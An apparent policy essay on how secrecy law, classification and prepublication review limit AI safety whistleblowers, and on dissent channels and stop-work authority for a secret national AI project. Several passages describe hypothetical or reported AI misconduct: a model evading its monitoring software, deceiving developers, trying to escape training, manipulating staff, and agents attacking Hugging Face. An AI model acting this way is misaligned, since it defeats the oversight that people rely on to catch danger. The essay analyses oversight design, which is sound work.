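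Under the order, staff who hold classified information can challenge its classification and are "encouraged and expected" to do so. Agencies must protect challengers from retribution, offer an impartial review and tell them that they can appeal to an interagency panel. Under the implementing rules, an agency has 60 days to give a first written answer, and the challenger can go to the panel if 120 days pass without one. A researcher could use this procedure to argue that a failed safety test should never have been classified. The procedure does not cover manuscripts submitted for prepublication review, and it does not settle whether the model is safe.

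### Secrets that need no contract

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* recounts how Congress kept the Manhattan Project's controls in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called Restricted Data. The 1954 Act that replaced it treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has no connection with the government. Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains how this "born secret" doctrine could apply to AI models.

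Their main precedent is a 1979 case against a magazine, The Progressive. Its writer, Howard Morland, had used interviews and public sources to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions. The government argued that it was dangerous to explain certain concepts together for the first time, and a judge temporarily banned the article. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the doctrine violates freedom of speech.

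Zhang and Henderson think a model that assembles a nuclear bomb design from public sources would probably be communicating Restricted Data. If so, a safety tester who got a model to produce such a design could be holding a state secret, even at a company with no government contracts. The tester could probably still warn people that the model gives dangerous nuclear help, but not show them the transcript that proves it.

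The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers private work. It lets agencies put a secrecy order on a patent application, and an inventor who violates the order faces up to two years in prison. In 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA) obtained an order against George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, and withdrew it after protests. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1980) covers invention secrecy, along with cryptography research and Restricted Data. The act would apply to little AI research, because a company that keeps a training recipe as a trade secret doesn't apply for a patent on it.

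### Proposals to extend these rules to AI

Some people who want AI research under similar rules are worried about AI's dangers rather than dissent. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a scheme based on the Atomic Energy Act, in which agencies could classify AI research done outside government and scientists could publish only what officials had declassified. They want to keep dangerous methods from rogue actors and rival states, and compare algorithmic advances to nuclear science.

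Mark and Scher also say American courts might strike the scheme down. Stopping people from publishing research is a "prior restraint", a ban on speech before it happens, and courts presume such bans are unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher expect academic research to get the most protection and commercial research possibly less. They think agencies would also need a new law from Congress to run such a scheme.

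Two proposals would be part of wider efforts to halt or slow AI development. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that high-risk organisations submit their results to a verification authority before publication, perhaps with automated classifiers to speed up the checks. It also suggests that researchers learn about whistleblower pathways. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would restrict several broad categories of research, and cites the Invention Secrecy Act as a precedent.

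A halt like this would depend on whistleblowers, because secret research is hard to detect from outside. A researcher who reported a forbidden training method would have to describe it, so they would need an explicit exemption from the ban on describing it.

The Constitution limits the government's power to stop people who never agreed to keep its secrets from publishing them. Anyone who signs a secrecy agreement to work on a classified project gives up most of that protection.

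### From breach of contract to crime

At a private company, an employee who reveals confidential information mainly risks being fired and sued. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for breaking nondisclosure agreements when he revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used data from millions of Facebook profiles. His disclosures led to federal inquiries. Stealing trade secrets can also be a crime, but the main federal offence requires an intent to benefit someone economically. Federal law gives immunity to people who pass a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report suspected lawbreaking.

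The Espionage Act of 1917 is much harsher. It applies to people who lawfully hold information relating to the national defence and willfully give it to somebody not entitled to receive it. If they pass on what they know rather than a document, prosecutors must also show that they had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign nation. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. The relevant section does not mention classification, which did not exist in its modern form in 1917, but prosecutors rely on it to show that the information was sensitive and that the recipient had no right to it.

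The act has no public-interest defence. At Daniel Ellsberg's trial in 1973, the judge would not let him explain why he had copied the Pentagon Papers. The case collapsed because of government misconduct before the jury reached a verdict. The NSA traced Reality Winner through its printing records, and she was sentenced to five years and three months in prison. An AI researcher who gave a journalist a classified test log could not win an acquittal by showing that the model was dangerous.

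### The duty to submit writing for approval

People who receive a clearance sign a lifelong agreement not to disclose classified information without permission. Those with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, as well as employees of agencies such as the CIA, also accept prepublication review. For the rest of their lives, they must submit any writing that touches on the classified subject before they show it to a publisher or anyone else not authorised to see it. Federal rules also bar contractors from releasing even unclassified information about a classified contract until the government approves.

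Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published *Decent Interval*, a critical account of the American evacuation of Saigon, without submitting it for review. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained nothing classified. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court nevertheless ruled six to three against him, without hearing oral argument. He had to hand over all his earnings from the book, including about $60,000 in advances, and submit his future writing for review. The majority reasoned that a former officer may misjudge what is harmless.

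In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), five former national security employees argued that review before publication had become too vague, slow and arbitrary. One of them, Mark Fallon, had waited about eight months for officials to review his book criticizing the torture of prisoners. A federal appeals court upheld the system as a reasonable way to protect secrets, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2022. If an AI researcher's warning about a model were delayed for eight months, the model could be out of use by the time the warning was published.

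Reviewers may remove only information that the government can properly keep secret, not opinions they dislike. But the dispute over John Bolton's memoir, which was highly critical of President Trump, shows how politics can interfere. In April 2020 the career official reviewing the book concluded that it no longer contained classified information. A political appointee then started a second review, and the Justice Department sued Bolton. The department dropped the case in 2021, under the next president.

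Secrecy agreements for federal employees must carry a notice that they do not override existing rights to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. An employee could therefore still use the official procedures even if a clause appeared to forbid all disclosure. Like the ban on retaliation through clearances, the notice covers serious dangers to public health or safety as well as lawbreaking. Contractors who do intelligence work can receive a narrower version, which preserves only disclosures essential to reporting a substantial violation of law. An AI researcher under that version who saw a lawful but reckless decision would have to find protection in another statute. Neither version permits disclosing classified information to the press.

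### One warning in three settings

Suppose an employee discovers that a model evaded its monitoring software during testing, and that managers deployed the model anyway. The table compares what the employee could do in California at a private company, at a company with classified contracts, and on a national AI project.

| | Private company | Classified contractor | National AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
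| Who may lawfully hear the full claim | Managers and the board; the employee's lawyer; state or federal authorities, if the report qualifies | Cleared people who need to know; the contracting agency; inspectors general and congressional committees, through official procedures | Cleared people who need to know; inspectors general and congressional committees, through official procedures |
| What a public statement must leave out | Trade secrets and other confidential details | Those details, the classified use and any government test results | Probably the whole claim, unless a reviewer clears it |
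| Penalty for telling a journalist everything | Dismissal and a lawsuit | Dismissal, a lawsuit, loss of clearance and up to ten years in prison per count | Dismissal, loss of clearance and up to ten years in prison per count |
| Whether SB 53 helps | Yes, for covered employees reporting a serious enough danger | Mostly for the unclassified part | Hardly at all |

At the private company, the employee's main problem is deciding whether the report qualifies for protection. Under SB 53, a model's deception of its developer is a critical safety incident if the model does it to get around monitoring and it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. An employee who had seen the behaviour only in such a test would have to rely on other parts of the law, for example by showing that the release created a serious danger or that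 the company had lied about it.

The employee could also resign and say publicly that they considered the company's released model unsafe. Jacob Coxon and David Robinson made similar general criticisms without publishing technical details. A company might sue over a more specific statement, but it would have to weigh the publicity from a lawsuit, and a judge could consider whether the public had an interest in hearing the statement.

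In the contractor employee's warning, the test result is probably unclassified if the company tested the model for its commercial customers, but the fact that an intelligence agency uses the model may be secret. The 2009 order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new that meets the usual standards for classification. So even if both facts were public, the government could argue that the link between them was secret, because an enemy could learn from it that a particular system had a particular weakness.

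Classification also prevents some internal reporting. If company directors or safety committee members lack clearance, the employee cannot tell them about the secret use, and they would oversee a launch without knowing its most dangerous purpose. The employee could report the test to California's attorney general but would have to leave out the classified deployment, and might then struggle to show why the result was urgent. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

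On a national project, the government could classify both halves from the start, along with the existence of the test. State law would offer employees little help, because SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity and states generally cannot regulate how the federal government treats its own employees. If a contractor ran the project on certain federal land, many state laws passed after the government took over the site might not apply either. The 2025 paper *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* finds it unclear how far existing federal whistleblower law would cover such a project.

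An employee who resigned from a national AI project might safely say in public only that they had reported a concern through official procedures. If officials replied that they had dealt with the concern, the employee could not lawfully explain why they disagreed.

### What outsiders could check

Independent scientists can often test a warning about a commercial model by trying to reproduce the behaviour once the model is public, and journalists can look for other witnesses. If the model runs only on a secret network, outsiders have to decide whom to trust. The secrecy also helps a mistaken or vindictive employee, because the project cannot publish the evidence that would refute their claims.

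Outside scrutiny of federal testing shrank during 2026. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre had published evaluations that identified, among other things, security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June, Senator Budd's office wrote its *CAISI Letter* (2026) in response to reports that officials had directed the centre to stop publishing its findings. Nextgov had already reported in *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) that the centre would test those companies' models in classified environments.

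In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British government testers until it was sure that American systems were secure (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the American testing centre, now renamed, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Each decision may have a security reason, but together they leave fewer independent experts who could confirm or reject an insider's claim.

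Classified tests can also be wrong. Under the June order, the NSA director decides which models count as "covered" frontier models, using a benchmark that the agency helps design. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside has both the expertise and the access to catch errors.

### The state secrets privilege

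If a dismissed researcher sues, the government may be able to keep the main evidence out of court. The state secrets privilege lets the head of a department withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The government can claim this privilege even when it is not a party to the case, so it could intervene in a researcher's lawsuit against a private contractor.

The Supreme Court established the modern rule on state secrets in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilian engineers had died when an Air Force bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and their widows asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the justices upheld its claim without reading the report. About half a century after the crash, one victim's daughter found a declassified copy, which described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment. The families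 tried to reopen the case, alleging fraud, but an appeals court found none because the report might still have revealed useful details about the aircraft.

The privilege can also end a case. In 2005 an appeals court dismissed a racial discrimination claim by Jeffrey Sterling, a CIA officer, because neither side could argue it without revealing secrets. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers California dismissed a suit by men who said a Boeing subsidiary had helped the CIA fly them to places where interrogators tortured them. The company was private, but the government intervened and claimed the privilege.

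A researcher who alleged that a contractor had fired them for reporting that a model had failed a test would need to show what the test found, whom they told and why managers wanted them silent. If the test log was classified, they might have to prove their case without it. An unclassified record of when they complained and how managers responded would improve their chances. Security rules might limit what that record could contain, but it would not need to describe the model.

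### Separating safety findings from technical secrets

Some safety findings would help an attacker. A report that explains how a model evaded its monitor could teach someone to make another model do the same. If the report also identifies a military system that still has the flaw, a foreign state would know which system to attack. People who want more openness mostly accept this. The Cato Institute (2026) agrees that officials should withhold details that could enable an AI-powered cyberattack, but wants targeted restrictions instead of secrecy over the whole process. The coalition that asked for the text of the White House framework in September also allowed for some withholding.

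De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes letting officials classify specific technical findings, but not the existence, duration or outcome of a review. Officials would publish each year how many models they had reviewed and what they had decided, and promptly announce any restriction and the reason for it. De Mooy points to export controls, under which the government has long published technical thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, while keeping its assessment methods secret.

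Under this approach, the public could learn that the model in the example had failed a monitoring test, who had approved its use and whether the project had added safeguards. The method of evasion and the monitor's weaknesses would remain secret. Congress and voters would know enough to question the decision, and an attacker would learn much less than from full disclosure.

Disclosure is difficult when a model is already in secret use and cannot be replaced quickly, because even revealing that it failed could help an enemy. Software security offers a partial solution. Researchers who find a flaw commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. Under the 2009 order, an official who cannot set an earlier date normally marks information for declassification after ten years, when a warning about an AI model would be out of date. A short period of secrecy, renewable only if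 someone outside the project agreed, would suit AI better. It would not resolve the case of a flaw that nobody can fix, which is when the public and attackers both have the most interest in knowing about it.

A presumption that risk assessments are unclassified would therefore be useful, but much of what it would require is already in the 2009 order. Officials must mark which parts of a document are classified and, whenever practicable, put small amounts of classified material in a separate addendum. Officials have still classified too much, and Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010 partly for that reason.

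Staff normally decide what to mark by following a classification guide, and the order lets the official responsible for the programme approve that guide. On an AI project, the person who approved a risky launch could therefore also decide in advance that launch assessments were secret. Requiring an independent safety official to approve the parts of the guide that cover risk would be a modest change, and it would take effect before any dispute arose. The project would also need to give a written reason for each passage it withheld, and an outside reviewer would need to answer within days.

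The government can withhold a document even if it is not classified. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported in August that the White House would not publish its testing framework, although only the benchmarks and thresholds in it were classified. After a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, the government released 132 pages of records in September. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without a duty to publish by a fixed date, officials could comply with a presumption against classification and still release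 nothing.

Redaction has a similar weakness, since readers cannot tell whether the hidden text needed to be removed. The officials who edited the Franck Report cut political criticism along with secrets. The Federation of American Scientists wants cleared research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the government's AI evaluation standards independently. Such a centre could also compare a redacted risk assessment with the original and certify that the deletions had not changed its meaning. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money, which would help when a company was at fault. But most of those on the federation's list depend on the Defense Department, so they would be less convincing judges of a national project that it ran.

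## Dissent channels and the authority to stop work inside a secret project

Employees who cannot legally warn the public about a secret project need some way to change its decisions from the inside. The most detailed design for this is in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which takes no position on whether the American government should centralise AI development. The paper proposes compulsory reports from technical teams, an emergency message system, a dissent channel and a right to halt training. Most of these copy procedures that government agencies or factories already use, some of which have long track records.

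### Compulsory reports and emergency messages

Technical teams would have to report on their models at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also have to report each time the project raised a model's effective compute by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a dangerous capability from an agreed list. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing power. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, those rules would produce six, three and two rounds of tests respectively.

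The reports would go to the project's leaders, an internal audit team and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe. Filing a report that is due anyway takes little courage. If every team reported to the same auditors, the auditors might also notice a danger that spans two compartments, such as the one the fictional Dr. Chen could see only in part. But the list covers only capabilities that someone has thought of, and a team leader who wants to continue can understate a worrying result.

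Hastings-Woodhouse proposes adapting CRITIC for sudden dangers. American agencies have used this system since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The State Department still runs exercises that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes. According to a 1979 description, any government official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency (NSA) could transmit it. In Hastings-Woodhouse's version for an AI project, contractors could also write messages, and the NSA would send them to the president and the project's own teams at the same time.

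Secrecy would barely harm this part of the design, because agencies built CRITIC to carry secrets. The NSA's role is a bigger problem. Its director has decided since June 2026 which models count as "covered" frontier models, so an engineer's warning might contradict the agency that has to forward it. Requiring the NSA to forward every properly written message would help, though the president would still need somebody to explain the warning.

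### How the NRC settles technical disputes

Most safety disagreements are not emergencies. For these, Hastings-Woodhouse wants a channel that has to settle the dispute. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 study of six federal agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that some agencies only make sure that leaders hear a dissenting view, while others investigate and reach a conclusion, mostly where the disagreements are technical. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal draws on this distinction.

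Hastings-Woodhouse's main model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power. The NRC created its Differing Professional Opinion process in 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. Under its current rules (NRC, 2023), an employee or contractor files a form explaining which settled position they think is wrong and what could happen if it stands. A panel, normally of three people, reviews the case. The objector may supply a list of candidates, from which one member is chosen, and no member should have authority over the objector. The panel agrees with the objector on a summary of the issues, reads records, interviews staff and writes a report.

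At the NRC, the panel only gives advice, although Hastings-Woodhouse mentions appealing its decision. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision. If an AI project copied this rule, the director who approved a risky training run could also rule on the objection to it.

A Nuclear Regulatory Commission employee whose dissent is rejected can appeal, usually to the agency's most senior career official, but a contractor cannot. The same limit would be a serious gap in a national AI project, where many researchers would probably work for contractors.

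Staff seldom use the differing professional opinion process, which covers settled positions. The NRC (2014) counted 28 cases since 2004, with 24 decisions and one withdrawal. Staff more often use non-concurrence, which covers positions still in draft. POGO found that non-concurrence averaged almost 15 cases a year from 2010 to 2018, compared with just over three for differing professional opinions. Non-concurrence looks like the better precedent for AI, because staff need to object before a model is trained or put to use, though Hastings-Woodhouse calls the differing professional opinion process the most instructive example.

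Objections sometimes lead to policy changes. In 2019 an employee challenged the NRC's position on reactor fuel, lost, appealed, and got the agency to clarify its policies. The official who heard the appeal credited the employee with several important changes. POGO says policy changes and commendations are "not uncommon" results, but it does not give a success rate.

The process has also been slow. Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, and the 2023 rules set a goal of 135 business days, plus 77 for an appeal. In March 2026 the agency cut the 135-day target to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Reviewers now work on a case full time, and a screening tool ranks each objection by its importance to safety. Two trials took an average of 7.5 business days, though both were non-concurrence cases.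 The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an outside group, had advised the NRC to keep matching its responses to the safety significance of the issue.

An AI project would need a process about this fast. But somebody has to rank an objection before the panel investigates it, and ranking is harder for a new kind of AI failure than for a reactor part with decades of operating records. POGO also reports that most dissenters in a 2018 survey cared more about whether the NRC's procedures worked than about how long they took.

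### What happened to the objectors

Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) policy forbids retaliation, yet staff have feared it for decades. An older audit, *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, found a strong belief among staff that filing a differing opinion would harm their careers. Raymond Gallucci, an NRC scientist who filed three, wrote in 2017 that managers had kept him off projects in his specialty. Troy Pruett, a senior manager who filed one, quoted executives calling such filings "nuclear bombs".

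In a 2016 survey at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), every respondent who had filed a differing professional opinion reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* points out that the published figure could reflect a single respondent, so it proves little by itself. But more than one person who had filed told its author privately that they had reported such consequences in the survey. The 2015 survey of all staff is better evidence. Only 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation.

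The agency's own study, released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that the data did not conclusively show widespread reprisal, but that fear of it might keep people quiet. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that when a senator raised complaints of retaliation that year, an NRC spokesman cited a division chief who had filed a formal objection as evidence that not all objectors fare badly.

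When officials released the 2018 study, they blacked out the response figures for people who had filed objections. So few had filed that even the statistics might have identified them. In a secret project, every individual complaint would carry the same risk of identifying the person who made it.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department has run its Dissent Channel since 1971. Employees who are American citizens can send a message directly to the secretary of state's policy planning staff, who usually reply within 60 days. *Dissent Channel* (1998), a version of the department's rules, promised "serious, high-level review and response", but nobody has to settle the disagreement.

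POGO found that, apart from a surge in the late 1970s, diplomats used the channel only five to ten times a year. Former officials told POGO that replies often just restated existing policy. Joseph Cassidy, who used the channel to challenge American political strategy in Iraq, recalled getting no formal reply. He later heard informally that his message had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

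Some dissent messages have had an effect. In a 2013 message, David Holmes argued that overlapping offices were confusing policy on Afghanistan and Pakistan. The diplomats' professional association, which gave Holmes an award, says the message led the State Department's leaders to reassess their approach. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits a more recent message, against dismantling the aid agency USAID, with prompting questions from Congress, though the administration still closed the agency.

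The messages that drew the most attention had leaked. In 2016 John Kerry, then secretary of state, met several diplomats who wrote a leaked message about Syria. In 2017 more than 1,000 employees signed a message against President Trump's first travel ban, and after it leaked, the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program or they can go". State Department leaders know that a message they ignore may end up in a newspaper. On a classified AI project, someone who leaked an objection could go to prison, so leaders could ignore it more safely.

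A dissent channel can also help leaders contain a disagreement. When the State Department created its channel, officials wanted to keep dissent "in the house" and required staff to classify their messages as top secret. In 1975 a House committee demanded a message criticising policy on Cyprus. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, persuaded the committee to accept a blend of several memos instead, and the dissenter said his memo had been cut up and mixed with "drivel".

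The department has confirmed retaliation in a few cases. In one, an ambassador to Ireland punished two subordinates who had used the channel in 1994. The secretary of state reprimanded the ambassador, who kept the job. Some diplomats still fear speaking up. In the American Foreign Service Association's *Trust is Gone* (2026), the union's president thanked members who had worried about answering a survey at all.

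The State Department (2026) exempts dissent messages from prepublication review, a rule worth copying because it lets employees send objections without an official's approval.

### The Energy Department's version

The Energy Department set up its own differing professional opinion process in 2005. This little-known process matters here because Harris and Harris wanted the department to supervise a national AI project, and the department relies on contractors. When POGO wrote, the department had about 14,000 employees and its contractors had over 95,000.

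Contractors' staff can use this process and appeal to headquarters. A senior department official has to approve any decision that departs from the panel's recommendations. Both rules improve on the NRC's. But a senior manager who works for the contractor may make the first decision, and the panel can consist of one person. The process covers only technical concerns about environment, safety and health, so an AI researcher could probably use it to object to a failed containment test but might have trouble using it to object to a decision to race.

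| | NRC, settled positions | State Department | Energy Department | Hastings-Woodhouse's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the objector gets | A ruling | A reply | A ruling | A ruling |
| Whether contractors can use it | Yes, but they cannot appeal | No | Yes, and they can appeal | Yes |
| Who decides | Usually the head of the office in dispute | Nobody has to | A manager, sometimes the contractor's own | A panel, perhaps of internal auditors |
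| Reported use | About three cases a year, 2010–2018 | Five to ten messages in most years | POGO gives no figures | Not yet built |

Low use does not prove that a channel has failed. Some former officials told POGO that it may mean staff are comfortable raising problems informally. POGO's other evidence, including the surveys and the accounts of retaliation, makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation.

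### Panels and surrogates among ten people

The NRC can usually find three experts for a review panel who did not work on the disputed decision. In a compartment of ten people, everyone who understands the work may have helped with it. Outsiders would need permission to enter, and whoever grants that permission could choose the panel by approving some candidates and delaying others. An objector who does not know who works in the rest of the project would also struggle to nominate a panel member.

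Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drawing the panel from the project's internal auditors. The project could give a pool of them advance clearance for every compartment, then pick three at random for each case. This would require the same exception to the strictest security rules that reviewers who see across compartments need.

The NRC's panels also consider only the issues raised in the original submission. This limit keeps a review manageable, but it wouldn't work for someone like Dr. Chen, who knows what is in the training data but needs the panel to find out what the training rewards. An AI project would have to let an objector submit a question instead of a complete argument, and let the panel look for the answer in other compartments.

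A surrogate who speaks for a dissenting employee would be the hardest part of a dissent channel to preserve inside a secret project. At the NRC, an employee who wants to stay hidden can give an unsigned objection to a manager or to the official who runs the dissent programme, who then represents the employee and relays messages. The surrogate knows the employee's identity, which the NRC warns it may not always be able to protect. The NRC does not accept fully anonymous submissions.

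The same rules normally expect employees to raise a disagreement with their managers first, and to say on the form whom they spoke to. If only ten people knew about a test result and one of them complained about it to a manager last week, filing through a surrogate would do little to hide that person's identity. The rules allow an exception for extenuating circumstances, and a secret project would need to make that exception routine.

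NASA has a stronger system for safety hazards. Staff mail their reports to an outside contractor, which removes identifying details before NASA sees them. Investigators may not try to identify the sender, and any who do so by accident must leave the case. People used the system at least 808 times in 33 years, or about 25 times a year. But if only ten people could have sent a report, even this system would not stop a manager from guessing who did.

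Auditors could partly protect objectors by also opening inquiries at random. If they opened nine random inquiries for every one that began with a complaint, and all of them looked alike, a manager facing an inquiry would see only a one-in-ten chance that someone had complained. This would take a lot of auditors' time, but the project would want some random checks anyway.

### Halting a training run

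A panel that takes two weeks cannot stop a model that seems to be escaping today. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore let any member of the technical staff, however junior, halt a training run:

1. Someone who suspects an extreme and imminent risk, such as a model trying to break out of its training environment, tells a designated contact.
2. The contact carries out the halt, with no need for anyone else's approval. Senior staff take turns in this role and avoid the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
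3. The person who asked for the halt justifies it to the compliance and risk monitoring teams, perhaps within an hour.
4. If the threat seems credible, the matter goes to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours.
5. Unless someone has resolved the concern by then, the board decides whether to extend the pause or resume. Before work resumes, the technical team must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing is safe.

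The president could also order a halt through the same contact.

Under this procedure, a junior engineer needs only a serious suspicion to stop the run for an hour, but the project needs good evidence to restart it after a long pause. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely.

Leaders who wanted to avoid a long pause would therefore have a strong reason to settle the matter before it reached the board. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against a hasty fix at this stage, because training a model out of visible bad behaviour can teach it to deceive. A simple safeguard would be to send the board a record of every halt, including those that ended within the hour.

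The idea has precedents in ordinary workplaces. Toyota lets anyone on a production line pull a cord to stop it over a defect or a danger, and many construction and manufacturing firms give staff "stop work authority". In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a worker's right to refuse a task that they reasonably fear could kill or seriously injure them. That right covers only the worker's own work, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting one person stop everyone's.

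The emergency procedure is too narrow because it applies only to training runs. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were already running inside OpenAI's research environment, so stopping a training run would not have stopped them. The contact would also need the power to shut down agents in internal use. A right to halt work helps only once somebody notices the danger, and OpenAI was slow to notice it.

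Compartments would also make it harder to stop dangerous work, because someone who sees a danger in one compartment may not know which training run to stop, or that it exists. The contact would need authority over every run and enough knowledge of them to act on a vague warning. A halt also makes it hard to keep the person who raised the concern anonymous, since everyone whose work has stopped will want to know why.

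Under the NRC's rules, which include no such right, employees must carry out a final decision even if they have filed an objection to it. For disputes that are serious but not urgent, NASA usually puts the contested decision on hold, but a manager can go ahead by formally accepting responsibility for the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse does not say whether work would continue while a dissent panel deliberated, and NASA's rule would be a sensible default.

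### The saboteur

A foreign agent could also misuse the right to halt work. Hastings-Woodhouse takes this objection seriously and suggests, as an alternative, that staff submit pause requests, which the compliance or risk monitoring team would have to review quickly. Whether this would be safe depends on how fast a model could get out of control. If it would take days, a half-hour review adds little risk. But some researchers think a model might improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this speculative but hard to rule out, and says the most cautious policy is an immediate halt.

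False alarms would waste little time if halts stayed short. If a project had 500 technical staff and each wrongly stopped the main run once every five years, there would be 100 halts a year. At an hour each, they would take up about 1% of the year, plus restart time. A saboteur could do more damage by halting the run every day, but would have to explain each halt to the compliance team and would soon attract suspicion. A saboteur who wanted to stay hidden would do much better to corrupt the training data.

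The greater risk is probably that security officers would treat honest people as saboteurs. An engineer who stopped a run twice over false alarms would look suspicious under an insider-threat programme, and colleagues who saw that engineer investigated might hesitate to stop a run themselves. The project could require evidence of bad faith before anyone opened a security inquiry into a halt. It could also judge halts by the quality of the engineer's reasons, so that careful engineers were not punished for being mistaken.

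Toyota's practice suggests a compromise between an immediate halt and a request. When a worker pulls the cord, a team leader typically has until the car reaches the end of the workstation to deal with the problem, or the line stops. In an AI project, a requested halt could take effect after ten minutes unless a reviewer rejected it in writing, so a slow or absent reviewer could not block it.

### Who chooses the board

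All of this depends on the board, because it makes the final decision on long pauses. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give it binding power over technical safety, including whether the project may train a much larger model or use a new one internally. Its members would be civilians with expertise in catastrophic AI risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests basing it on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members to that board, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three can come from one party. But it can only make recommendations, so Hastings-Woodhouse cites the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an example of binding power.

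The NRC's recent history shows that a president can reshape even a board with fixed seats and a partisan balance within about a year. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reported in February 2026 that President Trump had fired a Democratic commissioner, replaced the chair and required the White House to review draft rules. The administration says its changes will cut red tape and speed up construction.

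An AI board would be more exposed to political pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the board might need a supermajority to resume training after a pause. If it had five members and needed four votes, two members with doubts could keep training paused. A president who believed that China was about to overtake the United States would have a strong reason to replace them. If the project's leaders chose the board, they could appoint members who were unlikely to object, and no one would need to be replaced.

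Finding independent members would also be hard. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the project to have absorbed many of the people who understand frontier AI, and suggests recruiting from evaluators such as METR. Members would need security clearances, which the executive branch can revoke, so even a member with a fixed term could lose access to the evidence.

Dissenters at the NRC get some help from publicity, which dissenters in a secret project would lack. They can ask the agency to publish their case files, with or without their names. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray asked the NRC for every formal staff objection to how it was rewriting nuclear safety rules, along with management's replies. Members of Congress could make the same request of a secret AI project only if they knew what to ask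 for and had permission to read the answer.

### What AI companies have now

AI companies mostly offer employees ways to report a concern, without the right to a ruling that this design provides. California's SB 53 requires an anonymous reporting channel but not an expert panel, a reasoned decision or an appeal, so a company could comply and still leave a disagreement unresolved.

Companies had some channels before the law took effect. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, with an anonymous hotline. That month Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Staff could anonymously report suspected breaches to the official in charge of the policy, or to the board if the complaint was about that official. Such channels are less useful to someone who thinks the rules are too weak than to someone reporting that the company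 broke them, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful rival pulled ahead.

Some companies also have bodies that resemble parts of the design. Anthropic has a team whose job is to find weaknesses in its safety methods, which Hastings-Woodhouse suggests as a model for the project's auditors. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that in 2024 gained the power to delay a model's release. Delaying a release does not stop training or internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began. Companies have said little in public about whether a junior researcher could stop either.

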